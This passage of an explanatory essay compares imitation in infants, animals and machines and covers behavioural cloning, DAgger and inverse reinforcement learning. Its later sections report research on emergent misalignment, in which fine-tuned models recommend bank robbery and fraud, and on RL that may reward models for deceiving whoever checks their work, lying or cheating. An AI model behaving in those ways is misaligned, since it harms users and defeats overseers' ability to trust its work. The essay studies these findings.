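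The data also show how the earlier results could have come about. At one week and at nine weeks, infants stuck out their tongues more at an adult doing the same than at an adult opening her mouth. A study that compared only those two gestures would have found apparent imitation. But infants stuck out their tongues about as much at a happy face. Of the 36 combinations of gesture and age, 14 showed apparent imitation in at least one comparison, but none showed it in every comparison.

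*Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* notes that Meltzoff and others reanalysed these data and did find imitation of tongue protrusion, and that most of the studies with negative results tested babies more than a week old. But age cannot explain why those results differ from the 1977 experiments, which tested infants 12 to 21 days old. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?*, a pooled analysis of 33 samples of newborns, found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, but the results varied widely, and none of 13 differences in method accounted for the variation. The large effects tended to come from a few laboratories, and positive results were more likely to be published. The average is therefore a poor guide to what newborns do.

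When Patel brought up children who imitate, Sutton reasonably asked about their first six months. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may first appear at around six to eight months, which would give babies months to learn by other means. Children's imitation from their second year onward is harder to dismiss.

### What the adult was trying to do

In 1995 Andrew Meltzoff had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do things such as pull apart a toy dumbbell. The adult's hand kept slipping off the end, so the infants never saw the dumbbell come apart, but they pulled it apart about as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed. A learner that only copied movements would have reproduced the slip. These infants seem to have worked out what the adult was trying to do, although the tugging may also have drawn their attention to the part that comes off.

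György Gergely and colleagues found evidence in 2002 that infants also take the adult's circumstances into account. Their 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by leaning forward and pressing it with her forehead. Some saw her do it with her hands free, and others while she held a blanket around her shoulders, as if she were cold. A week later, 69% of infants in the first group used their heads, against 21% in the second. The infants may have inferred that using the head mattered when the adult's hands were free, but that when her hands were busy she had a reason to use her head that didn't apply to them. But the hands-free version may just have been easier to copy, because the adult rested her hands on the table, as an infant would to steady itself while leaning forward.

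How a learner could infer a goal from behaviour is a separate problem, which AI researchers have tried to solve with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Both experiments are evidence against the idea that children's early copying is mechanical. Slightly older children, however, copy in a way that looks very mechanical.

### The hole at the top of the box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used a box with a hole in the top and another in the front. A person pushed or dragged a bolt away from the top hole and poked a stick into it, which achieved nothing because a barrier lay underneath. The person then opened a door at the front, put the stick into the front hole and pulled out a reward. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear so anyone could see the stick hit the barrier.

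The observers were 12 chimpanzees, two to six years old, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 nursery children in Scotland, averaging just over four years old. The chimpanzees got food and the children got stickers. Half of each group began with the opaque box and half with the clear one. The figures below are the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Observers | Opaque box | Clear box |
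|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step mainly when they could not tell that it was useless. Those that began with the clear box continued to skip the step when the box was opaque. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, so they seem to have understood enough about contact and barriers to recognize that the step was useless. The children kept poking the stick into the top hole even when the box was clear.

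The children apparently did not copy the useless steps to please the experimenter, at least not in any simple way. In a pilot study, children had said that the game was about copying, so in the main experiment the adult told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. The comparison with chimpanzees has a weakness, because both groups watched a human, which may have made the demonstration less interesting to the chimpanzees. Still, *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that later studies also found no copying of visibly useless steps in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans.

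Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named this habit *overimitation* in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, and tried to talk children out of it. They trained three- to five-year-olds to spot pointless steps, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking out a toy. The children then watched an adult operate an unfamiliar object with some pointless steps mixed in. They still copied these steps, often even under time pressure or after a direct warning. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate action as evidence of how an object works. On this account, a child pokes the stick into the top hole because the child believes this helps.

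False beliefs about the object may explain why some preschoolers copy pointless actions on strange boxes, but they can't be the whole explanation. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of schoolchildren copied a pointless action on familiar objects at least once. Older children did so more often, and the children were more likely to copy actions they rated as silly. A child with a false belief about the object should have rated those actions as sensible. Adults do this too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an actor pose as a visitor and open it, adding useless steps. Most of the adults and children who were watching copied every useless step, although none knew it was an experiment.

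The social explanation is that people copy to do things the way others do them. If so, the amount of copying should vary with upbringing, and some evidence suggests it does. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reviews experiments in which San children in southern Africa overimitated as often as preschoolers in Brisbane. Aka forager children in central Africa overimitated much less than the children of their farming neighbours, the Ngandu, and less than Aka adults. Even the Aka children performed the useless actions more often than not.

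Whether children learn good values by imitation depends partly on whom they copy. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children who were shown how to work a box copied useless steps equally from a helpful model and an antisocial one. They favoured the helpful model only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

### Knowing how to hit a doll

All these experiments measure what children do, which may be less than what they have learned. In 1965 the psychologist Albert Bandura showed 66 nursery children, aged about three and a half to six, a film of a man attacking an inflatable doll. The man hit it with a mallet, threw balls at it and shouted a phrase with each attack. The film had three endings. In one, another adult praised the man and gave him sweets. In the second he was scolded and spanked, and in the third nothing happened to him.

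Bandura then left each child in a room with a similar doll. Children who had seen the man punished copied fewer of his attacks than the others did. But when an experimenter offered juice and stickers for each thing they could remember the man doing, the difference between the groups disappeared. The children who had seen him punished had learned as much from watching him as the others had.

Tolman's rats had also shown that learning something is separate from acting on it. Bandura's experiment went further, because the children learned attacks they had neither performed nor been rewarded for. Thorndike's law of effect cannot explain this learning, since the children had made no response for satisfaction to strengthen. Reward does explain a lot about when they used what they had learned, even when the reward went to somebody else, because seeing what happened to that person changed what they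 expected.

The children's behaviour is a problem for both sides of the podcast argument. They learned new behaviour without trial and error, contrary to Sutton's picture of infants, but they did not simply copy what they had seen. Behavioural cloning does not separate learning an action from performing it, because training directly changes which action the model outputs.

### Practising from memory

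Songbirds learn to sing by combining imitation with trial and error. A young male zebra finch hears an adult, usually his father, singing near the nest and memorizes the song. According to *An Automated Procedure for Evaluating Song Imitation*, he starts to babble about 30 days after hatching, producing highly variable sounds. Over the following weeks, the babble turns into a fairly close copy of the adult's song.

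Experiments with white-crowned sparrows separated the two stages, which fall in different seasons in that species. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* describes how a young sparrow that hears adult song in spring, and then lives alone, still develops a normal song when it begins to sing in autumn. Its song does not develop properly if it never hears an adult, because it has no adult song to remember, or if experimenters deafen it after it hears one but before it starts to practise, because it cannot hear its own voice.

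A young finch learns from its father's song what to sound like, but not which muscles to move. It has to find that out by singing, listening, and keeping the variations that come closer to what it remembers. *Rules and mechanisms for efficient two-stage learning in neural circuits* puts this practice at about 1,000 songs a day for about a month. Sutton said that an infant might want to make the same sounds as an adult but has no target for its actions. That is true of the finch's muscle movements, but the finch does have a target for the resulting sound, which it learned from its father.

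*Correctness is its own reward* describes this as reinforcement learning with a reward function that the learner builds for itself. The finch's reward depends on how closely the song it hears itself sing matches the song it remembers, and the dopamine system appears to help it learn from that. For the finch, then, r in the TD formula depends on a memory, so two finches with the same brain circuits and the same learning rule will find different songs rewarding if they grew up near different fathers. The finch uses reinforcement learning to meet a standard that it gets through imitation.

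The finch shows that a brain can learn a single song by storing an example and then finding it rewarding to match it, using circuits that evolved for singing. This doesn't establish that children acquire kindness or fairness the same way. A song is also easy to compare with a remembered song, but it is far from obvious what a child would compare its own generosity with.

### Learning to copy

In *Imitation* (2016), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes took the negative results from Oostenbroek and colleagues as a sign that humans learn to imitate rather than being born able to. She had already proposed how they might learn. When a baby raises its eyebrows, a parent often raises theirs in reply, so the baby sees the movement while feeling itself make it. In her account, after many such moments the sight and the movement become linked, by much the same process that links a bell with food.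 Seeing raised eyebrows can then prompt the baby to raise its own. By joining such links in a new order, a child can copy a sequence it has never performed.

This theory solves the correspondence problem without an inborn code, but it depends heavily on the child's surroundings. The baby needs people who copy it, and later it needs mirrors, clapping games, dances or other chances to see an action while performing it. That would help explain why chimpanzees raised by humans imitate better than those raised by their mothers.

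Some of the best evidence that imitation depends on learned links between seeing and doing comes from adults. When a person watches someone else move an index finger, the muscles of the watcher's own index finger normally become slightly active. In one experiment, people practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move activated their little finger more. That training can redirect the link so easily suggests that it comes from experience, but does not prove it, because people can also retrain responses they were born with. The theory also does not settle why children are so keen to copy. They might inherit the motivation, or pick it up because adults so often reward them for copying.

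If Heyes is right, imitation is built from simpler learning processes that squirrels also have, so Sutton is correct that it is not a basic learning process. Imitation could still be important. Reading is not a basic process either, but a person who never learned to read would know much less.

### Spaghetti and seals

How much copying matters seems to depend on the skill being learned. In 2009 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had a succession of small groups each build the tallest tower they could from raw spaghetti. The towers grew taller from one group to the next, and they improved just as much when newcomers saw only the last finished tower as when they could watch the builders at work. Learning to make a stone hand axe takes hundreds of hours of practice, but here too exact gestures matter less than where and how hard the hammer hits the stone. Emulation with a lot of trial and error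 may be enough for such skills.

Henrich's seal hunt is more like the opaque box. So is the preparation of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. In parts of Africa and South America, people make it safe by a long sequence of cutting, soaking and drying, with little idea of why it works. A cook who skipped the steps that seemed pointless, as a chimpanzee might, could slowly poison the family. Trial and error works badly when the error shows up much later or kills the learner. In those conditions, the benefit of copying everything an experienced adult does on purpose outweighs a few wasted actions, like the unnecessary pokes at the plastic box. But children who copy this way also learn useless or harmful customs, because they can't tell them from the useful ones.

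Sutton's description therefore fits Thorndike's cats and dogs well, and probably the first months of human life. Chimpanzees can copy actions, but they do it mainly when they can't see a more direct way to the reward. Children copy far more than they need to, but selectively. They are more likely to copy an action that looks deliberate, and less likely to copy one they have seen end badly for someone else. They largely ignore how efficient the action is, though that is the only thing that would matter to a simple reward learner.

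Imitation in animals and children is not much like supervised learning in a machine. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later granted that human cultural learning differs from supervised learning, but added that people do not collect a well-defined numerical reward either. Behavioural cloning gives a model the demonstrator's actions in the same form as its own outputs, as text does for a language model, so the model, unlike an animal or child, has no correspondence problem to solve. The order of learning also differs. Patel points out that a person is a reward learner who can choose when to imitate, while developers first train a language model only to imitate, and then train it with rewards.

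## Does a machine that imitates people acquire their values?

Around 1990, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University learned to steer by copying a human driver. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes its control system, a small neural network called ALVINN.

ALVINN learned by behavioural cloning. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while a camera filmed the road. The system shrank each frame to 30 by 32 pixels, and the network turned those 960 numbers into a steering direction. It learned by backpropagation to match the direction the driver chose. After about five minutes of training, the network could steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. It received no reward and no description of what the driver was trying to do.

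Pomerleau saw a flaw in the method. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of getting back there after drifting. From each frame, his software therefore made 14 more in which the van seemed to be off to one side or pointing the wrong way, and it changed the steering direction to one that would bring the van back.

ALVINN had another problem after training on a dirt road with blurred edges and a ditch on the right. It drove well in the direction it had trained in, but swerved from side to side when it drove the other way, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on its left. The network had copied the driver's steering without learning the driver's reason for it, much as the tea robot learned to serve whatever was in the red tin.

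Roboticists had a practical reason to put up with such problems. *Is Imitation Learning the Route to Humanoid Robots?* (Schaal, 1999) considers a Honda robot with 30 joints. Even if each joint could only move forwards, move backwards or stay still, the robot would have about 200 trillion (3³⁰) possible actions at every instant. It could not search that many by trial and error, but a demonstration shows it which few are worth trying.

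Schaal also pointed out that a robot that directly copies its teacher's actions needs no information about the teacher's goal. This makes learning much simpler, but the robot can't improve by itself because it has no measure of which attempts are better. In one project, a robot arm copied a person playing a ball-and-cup game, and it succeeded only after researchers gave it a measure of success and let it practise. A zebra finch practises its song in a similar way, but it gets its standard from its father rather than from programmers.

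### One mistake in a hundred

A cloned driver that drifts towards the kerb sees a view that was not in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it somewhere even less familiar. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the expected number of mistakes when the learner acts alone can be as high as T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the share of steps on which the learner would act differently from the expert in situations the expert encounters. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, that is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so every step could be wrong. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, the expected number would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

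For example, suppose a learner agrees with the expert on every step of a 100-step drive except the first, where it turns the wrong way out of the car park. Its error rate on the expert's recordings is 1%. On its own, it turns the wrong way every time and spends the other 99 steps on streets it has never seen. If it instead had a 1% chance of making a mistake at every step, and could not undo any mistake, it would get about 37 steps wrong on average. The error rate on the recordings is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how the learner will do alone.

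Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings. The learner then tries the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it encounters with the action the expert would have taken. The programmers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the learner on all of them, and repeat the process.

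In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were too similar to teach recovery from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never after 15. In a Super Mario game, a cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of what to do from there. Players trained with DAgger eventually learned to get unstuck.

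The guarantee for this kind of training replaces T²ε with uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can recover almost at once, u is about 1, and the bound on the expected cost in the example falls from 100 to 1. If a single mistake ruins everything, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

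DAgger is closer than behavioural cloning to the way people teach each other to drive, with an instructor sitting beside the learner. It also shows that recordings of good conduct would contain little about how to recover from misconduct. A model trained only on honest people's statements would have few examples of what an honest person does after telling a lie. Someone would have to supply them, perhaps for situations no honest person had ever been in.

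In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved a more favourable result for cloning. They analysed training with logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to the expert's action. With this loss, the total harm from mistakes grows at most in proportion to T, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, one model handles every step, and the model is capable of matching the expert exactly. Under those conditions, querying the expert during training, as DAgger does, brings no general advantage. Developers pretrain language models with the same loss, which may help explain why one badly chosen word does not usually wreck a long answer.

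Imitation is harder for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary smoothly, as steering angles do, simple learners' errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. With discrete choices, such as words, errors grow at most polynomially. Many robots now use *action chunking*, committing to several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that this helps mainly because the robot bases its later actions on an observation made before it had drifted far.

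### Hands and grippers

ALVINN and its driver used the same steering wheel, so the driver's actions were already in a form the network could output. As Schaal noted, though, a learner normally can't see the teacher's motor commands. A robot watching a person pour tea sees the arm move but not the signals that moved it, and its own arm may have different joints.

A baby trying to copy an adult's tongue movements faces the correspondence problem. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* defines a solution as a way of pairing the two bodies' states and actions so that matching actions, begun from matching states, lead to matching states. The bodies don't have to be alike. Dolphins imitating people, for example, raise their tails out of the water when a person raises their legs.

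An imitator can usually match a demonstration in more than one way. If someone unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, an imitator could copy the careful unwrapping or just get at the chocolate. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn show that the best match depends on whether error is measured in actions, resulting states or goals, and the demonstration does not settle which measure to use. Copying someone's values involves the same choice. A person who wants to be as generous as a richer friend could give the same sum or the same share of their income.

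For physical skills, more data has made the difference between human and robot bodies less of an obstacle. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) notes that even a perfectly understood human demonstration is hard to convert into a gripper's movements. But *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that robot models start to benefit from videos of people once they have trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. The videos nearly doubled performance in situations that only the human data had covered. *HumanScale* (2026) found that performance on unfamiliar tasks kept improving with more pretraining on first-person human video, but stopped improving with more pretraining on robot recordings. Training afterwards on a smaller amount of robot data could correct for the different body.

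### Reading and doing

A language model avoids the correspondence problem, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks makes it a very odd sort of imitator. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that pretraining turns an observation directly into a behaviour. If the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. When a person listens to someone talk, the brain learns to predict sounds, but speaking requires commands to the mouth, and there is no simple way to turn those predictions into commands.

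Byrnes argues that people imitate others because they want to, and that this desire comes directly or indirectly from the brain's reward signals. A teenager may take up skateboarding because somebody they admire does it, or be put off because somebody they despise does. A pretrained model learns to write like both skateboarders without admiring or despising either.

Byrnes considers such mechanical copying the main reason why current language models are mostly nice. Most people who write kindly are not waiting for a chance to betray the reader, so a model that copies their writing will usually stay kind when the situation changes. Byrnes is much more worried about a future AI that learns like a brain, entirely by RL. It would learn facts from watching people, such as that those who queue get ice cream, without being inclined to copy them. Byrnes expects it to be kind only when that is useful,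 unless its reward function makes kindness rewarding in itself.

Byrnes probably overstates how far human imitation depends on wanting to imitate, since watching a finger move activates the watcher's own finger muscles slightly, regardless of what they want. But if Heyes is right that people have to learn such links between seeing and doing, that supports part of Byrnes's contrast, because a language model doesn't have to learn them.

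Patel, replying to Sutton, denies that imitation learning and RL are different in kind. He describes imitation learning as RL with very short episodes, in which the model guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) and gets a reward that depends on how well it predicted the real one. The math partly supports him, since RL that gave a point for each correct guess would change the model in the same direction as imitation learning. But if the model gave the correct next word a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 1,000 guesses on average to earn its first point, while imitation learning would show it the correct word and raise that probability immediately.

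Most of what worries Byrnes, however, does not arise in one-word episodes. In pretraining, the model's guess does not affect what comes next in the text, so training cannot reward the model for steering events. In later RL, an episode may last for tens of thousands of tokens and end in a single reward, which reinforces whatever led to it, and that can include deceiving the person who checks the work. Even if the two kinds of learning are continuous, as Patel says, they can teach very different behavior.

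Patel mainly argues that imitation gives RL a starting point. Developers have used RL to train models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he thinks RL could not have produced them from scratch, because an untrained model would almost never produce a correct proof by chance. Human examples are not always necessary, though. In the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned without any human games and became better than AlphaGo, which had started by learning from them.

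Byrnes attributes language models' niceness to pretraining, so how much each stage of training contributes to a model matters for its values. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) says that language models' capabilities come "overwhelmingly from pretraining". *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the idea with invented numbers for the chance that a model solves a hard proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after learning from feedback, and 30% after RL on problems with checkable answers. Counted in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement. But someone using the model would mostly notice the rise from 1% to 30%, which came from RL.

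The remark is also becoming dated, because Byrnes was describing models for which such RL still made a fairly small, though growing, contribution. Later in 2025 Patel wrote that current models undergo a lot of it, and developers have relied on it more heavily since then. Byrnes had already said that the rule of thumb might fail if RL scaled up, and that people should then worry more about deception. It is still plausible that a model could not learn much by RL without pretraining first, but we can no longer safely assume that RL makes only small adjustments.

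### From insecure code to bank robbery

The size of a training stage is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called *emergent misalignment*.

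*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. What the code implied about its writer's intentions seems to have mattered.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model fine-tuned on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models fine-tuned on good advice did not become misaligned.

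The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a model with RL that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model could hardly have learned a whole villainous personality from scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several features seemed to represent misaligned characters, and the most influential was labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. When a model had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure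 code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the effect.

These experiments are good evidence that a model learns more from imitation than a collection of separate habits. Insecure code and bank robbery have little in common except that the same sort of person would recommend both. To generalize from one to the other, a model must have learned which kinds of conduct go together in people, which is a substantial part of understanding human values.

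Having values of one's own also requires some stability, and models appear much less stable than people. A model trained further on insecure code can start recommending crimes such as bank robbery, and 200 harmless examples can be enough to reverse the change. A programmer who spent a month writing insecure code for a dishonest employer would probably not change so broadly, and if they did, 200 harmless examples would be unlikely to change them back. Pretraining seems to teach a model to imitate many characters, good and bad, and a little further training can change which one it imitates.

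### What later training leaves behind

If pretraining supplies the characters, reading about bad ones might make a model bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four models with downloadable weights. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content turned into artificial pairs of instructions and responses did. A model can apparently learn to predict a villain's words without becoming more villainous, but training it to answer users as a villain would is much riskier. Byrnes's phrase about turning observations into behaviour therefore needs some qualification, because it seems to matter whether the model is learning a character's words or its own replies.

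*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether the effects of pretraining text persist after later training. It compared two models, one pretrained on an ordinary mix of text and the other given extra text about AI systems that behave well. Both then went through the same later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra text gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other, so the later training had not erased the difference.

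A model given extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model after the same later training, so it did not simply adopt the behaviour it had read about. The paper suggests that meeting bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away, although some other ways of adding such text did cause lasting harm.

A long course of RL that rewarded cheating would be a harder test, and Byrnes expects niceness to fade under it. Human feedback can remove openly bad conduct, but it cannot distinguish a model that is sincerely kind from one that acts kind until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. RL on tasks with checkable results then reinforces whatever succeeds. Byrnes cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones, but grants that faulty training tasks, which developers can fix, allowed some of the cheating.

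Wang and colleagues' RL experiments give some reason to think that starting with a well-behaved model helps. When they rewarded models for bad advice, those with safety training became substantially less misaligned than those without it. Safety training made no such difference when they fine-tuned models on written examples of bad advice. They suggest that the starting point may matter more in RL because the model learns from its own attempts. If a model seldom tries anything harmful, the reward has little harmful behavior to reinforce. Even so, many of the safety-trained models in the RL experiments became misaligned.

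## Can values be inferred from watching behaviour?

ALVINN copied its driver's steering without learning that the driver was trying to stay on the road. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to recover the aim as well, by searching for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), partly to help scientists model how animals and people learn. Three years earlier, Montague and Dayan had published a model of foraging bees in which reward depended on the nectar in each flower. A real bee may also care about distance, time, and danger from wind and predators, and nobody knows in advance how much each matters. Russell suggested treating the reward function as unknown and inferring it from the bee's behaviour.

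Suppose a bee's reward for visiting a flower is the nectar it gets minus w for every metre it flies. One day it passes up a foxglove with 5 units of nectar, 300 metres away, for some clover with 2 units, 50 metres away. If the bee maximises its reward, 2 − 50w is at least 5 − 300w, so w is at least 0.012. The next day it finds a similar foxglove only 200 metres away and prefers that to the clover. Now 5 − 200w is at least 2 − 50w, so w is at most 0.02. Two choices have narrowed w to between 0.012 and 0.02, but only because we assumed that the bee cares about nothing except nectar and distance. A bee that ignored distance and disliked the first day's wind might have made the same choices.

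### A bee that wants nothing

Russell and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The observer knows which situations can arise, which actions are available, how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, the discount factor γ, and the agent's policy. Only the reward function R is missing. The task is to find an R for which the agent's policy achieves the highest possible expected value of

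R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the situations the agent passes through. Now let R be 0 everywhere. The sum is 0 whatever the agent does, so no policy beats any other, and every policy is optimal. A bee that wants nothing is therefore a perfect explanation of anything a bee does.

Many less trivial reward functions usually fit the behaviour as well. Ng and Russell proposed preferring those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of 0 everywhere, which gives no margin. The rule is a sensible way to break ties, but it provides no evidence about bees, and it could attribute a strong preference for clover to a bee that has only a slight one.

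IRL can work well when researchers already know roughly what people might care about. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records and about 20 features of roads and routes to infer drivers' preferences. Their program could recommend routes and predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. By 2022, many people working on alignment thought IRL was the most promising path, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* The column expressed doubt because ethical ideas depend so heavily on context. For example, people want an assistant to be truthful, but also to protect someone's privacy or avoid an insult.

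### Reading a goal in a maze

People infer aims from behaviour all the time. A woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the way she came, and a passer-by may guess that she has changed her mind, or that she has just finished an errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by assuming that others act fairly sensibly, and then working backwards with Bayes' rule:

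P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

Suppose a figure in a maze is heading for one of two doors, A or B, which seem equally likely at first. A figure heading for door A would step north 80% of the time, and one heading for door B 20%. After one step north, the probability of door A is 80%. After two, it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If a wall blocks the direct route to door B, so that a figure heading there would also have to go north, the same steps give almost no evidence about the goal.

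Baker and colleagues showed people animations of this kind and asked them to judge the figure's goal during the movement, judge it afterwards, or predict what the figure would do next. In their model, every step carried a small penalty until the figure reached its goal, and the figure usually, but not always, took the route with the smallest total penalty. People's answers were close to the model's, provided that it allowed for changing goals and stops along the way.

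Infants between six and twelve months old expect even simple moving shapes to take an efficient route to a goal. Gergely and colleagues found that infants could infer the surroundings, the action or the goal if they knew the other two. Liu and Spelke (2016) note that by the age of five, children assume that people plan to get the greatest benefit for the least effort, but that it is still unknown whether infants begin with this assumption.

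The maze experiments are good evidence about how people infer goals from behaviour, but they cannot show that those inferences are correct outside the laboratory. The experimenters choose all of a figure's goals and make it pursue them efficiently. People are often much worse at getting what they want, and an observer who assumes they are efficient will treat their mistakes as preferences.

### Martin's Fridays

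Suppose Martin plans to go swimming every Saturday morning, but most Fridays he goes out with friends, drinks too much and sleeps through his swim. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide any account of what Martin wants into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns his wants into actions and includes all his biases. At least four combinations of p and R fit his behaviour, meaning that p(R) equals his policy.

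| Reading | How Martin chooses | What Martin wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fairly well, but badly on Friday nights | Health and friends |
| Mirror image | By the ordinary method with every score reversed | Illness and loneliness |
| Perfect planner | Without ever making a mistake | Whatever he does, hangovers included |
| No goal | By following a fixed script | Nothing |

The mirror image fits the same behaviour because its two reversals cancel out. If Martin values an evening with friends at 3 and an evening alone at 1, and picks the option with the higher value, he sees his friends. He also sees them if the values are −3 and −1 and he picks the option with the lower value.

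More watching would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what Martin would do in every possible situation, and all four readings still fit. This is worse than the ambiguity about the bee, which shrank with its second choice. Asking Martin doesn't settle it either, because his answer is more behaviour. The mirror-image Martin gets everything backwards, so he too would say that he wants to be healthy.

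When theories fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Turning the ordinary reading into its mirror image takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. The no-goal reading needs only a program for Martin's behaviour and a reward of zero. Every reading that fits must contain enough information to produce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the no-goal reading.

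The ordinary reading is probably much longer, because it has to specify how much each bias distorts each choice. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone separating what those people wanted from the bias would have to measure the bias for each product. Judgements of what is reasonable also vary. Americans and Indians, for instance, have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

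Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but do not prove it, and program lengths also depend on the programming language. But even if the ordinary reading were the simplest, its exact opposite would be almost as simple, and a machine that acted on the opposite would try to make Martin ill and lonely.

They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. They conclude that inferring values requires assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, about which aims are likely or what counts as choosing well. They call these *normative assumptions*, and do not conclude that inferring values is hopeless.

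### Friday at noon

One response is to study the mistakes people make and include them in the model of how people plan. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for several biases, including hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly.

Suppose Martin divides the worth of any reward by 1 plus the number of hours until he gets it. Before discounting, drinking at 8 p.m. on Friday is worth 4 and swimming at 8 a.m. on Saturday is worth 10. At noon on Friday, the drinking is worth 4/9, or 0.44, and the swim is worth 10/21, or 0.48, so he packs his swimming bag. At 8 p.m., the drinking is worth 4 and the swim is worth 10/13, or 0.77, so he drinks instead.

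An observer who thinks Martin makes only random mistakes will conclude, after watching enough Fridays, that he likes drinking more than swimming, because random mistakes would not all go the same way. If the observer's model instead includes hyperbolic discounting, they can explain both the packed bag and the hangover, and infer that he values the swim more.

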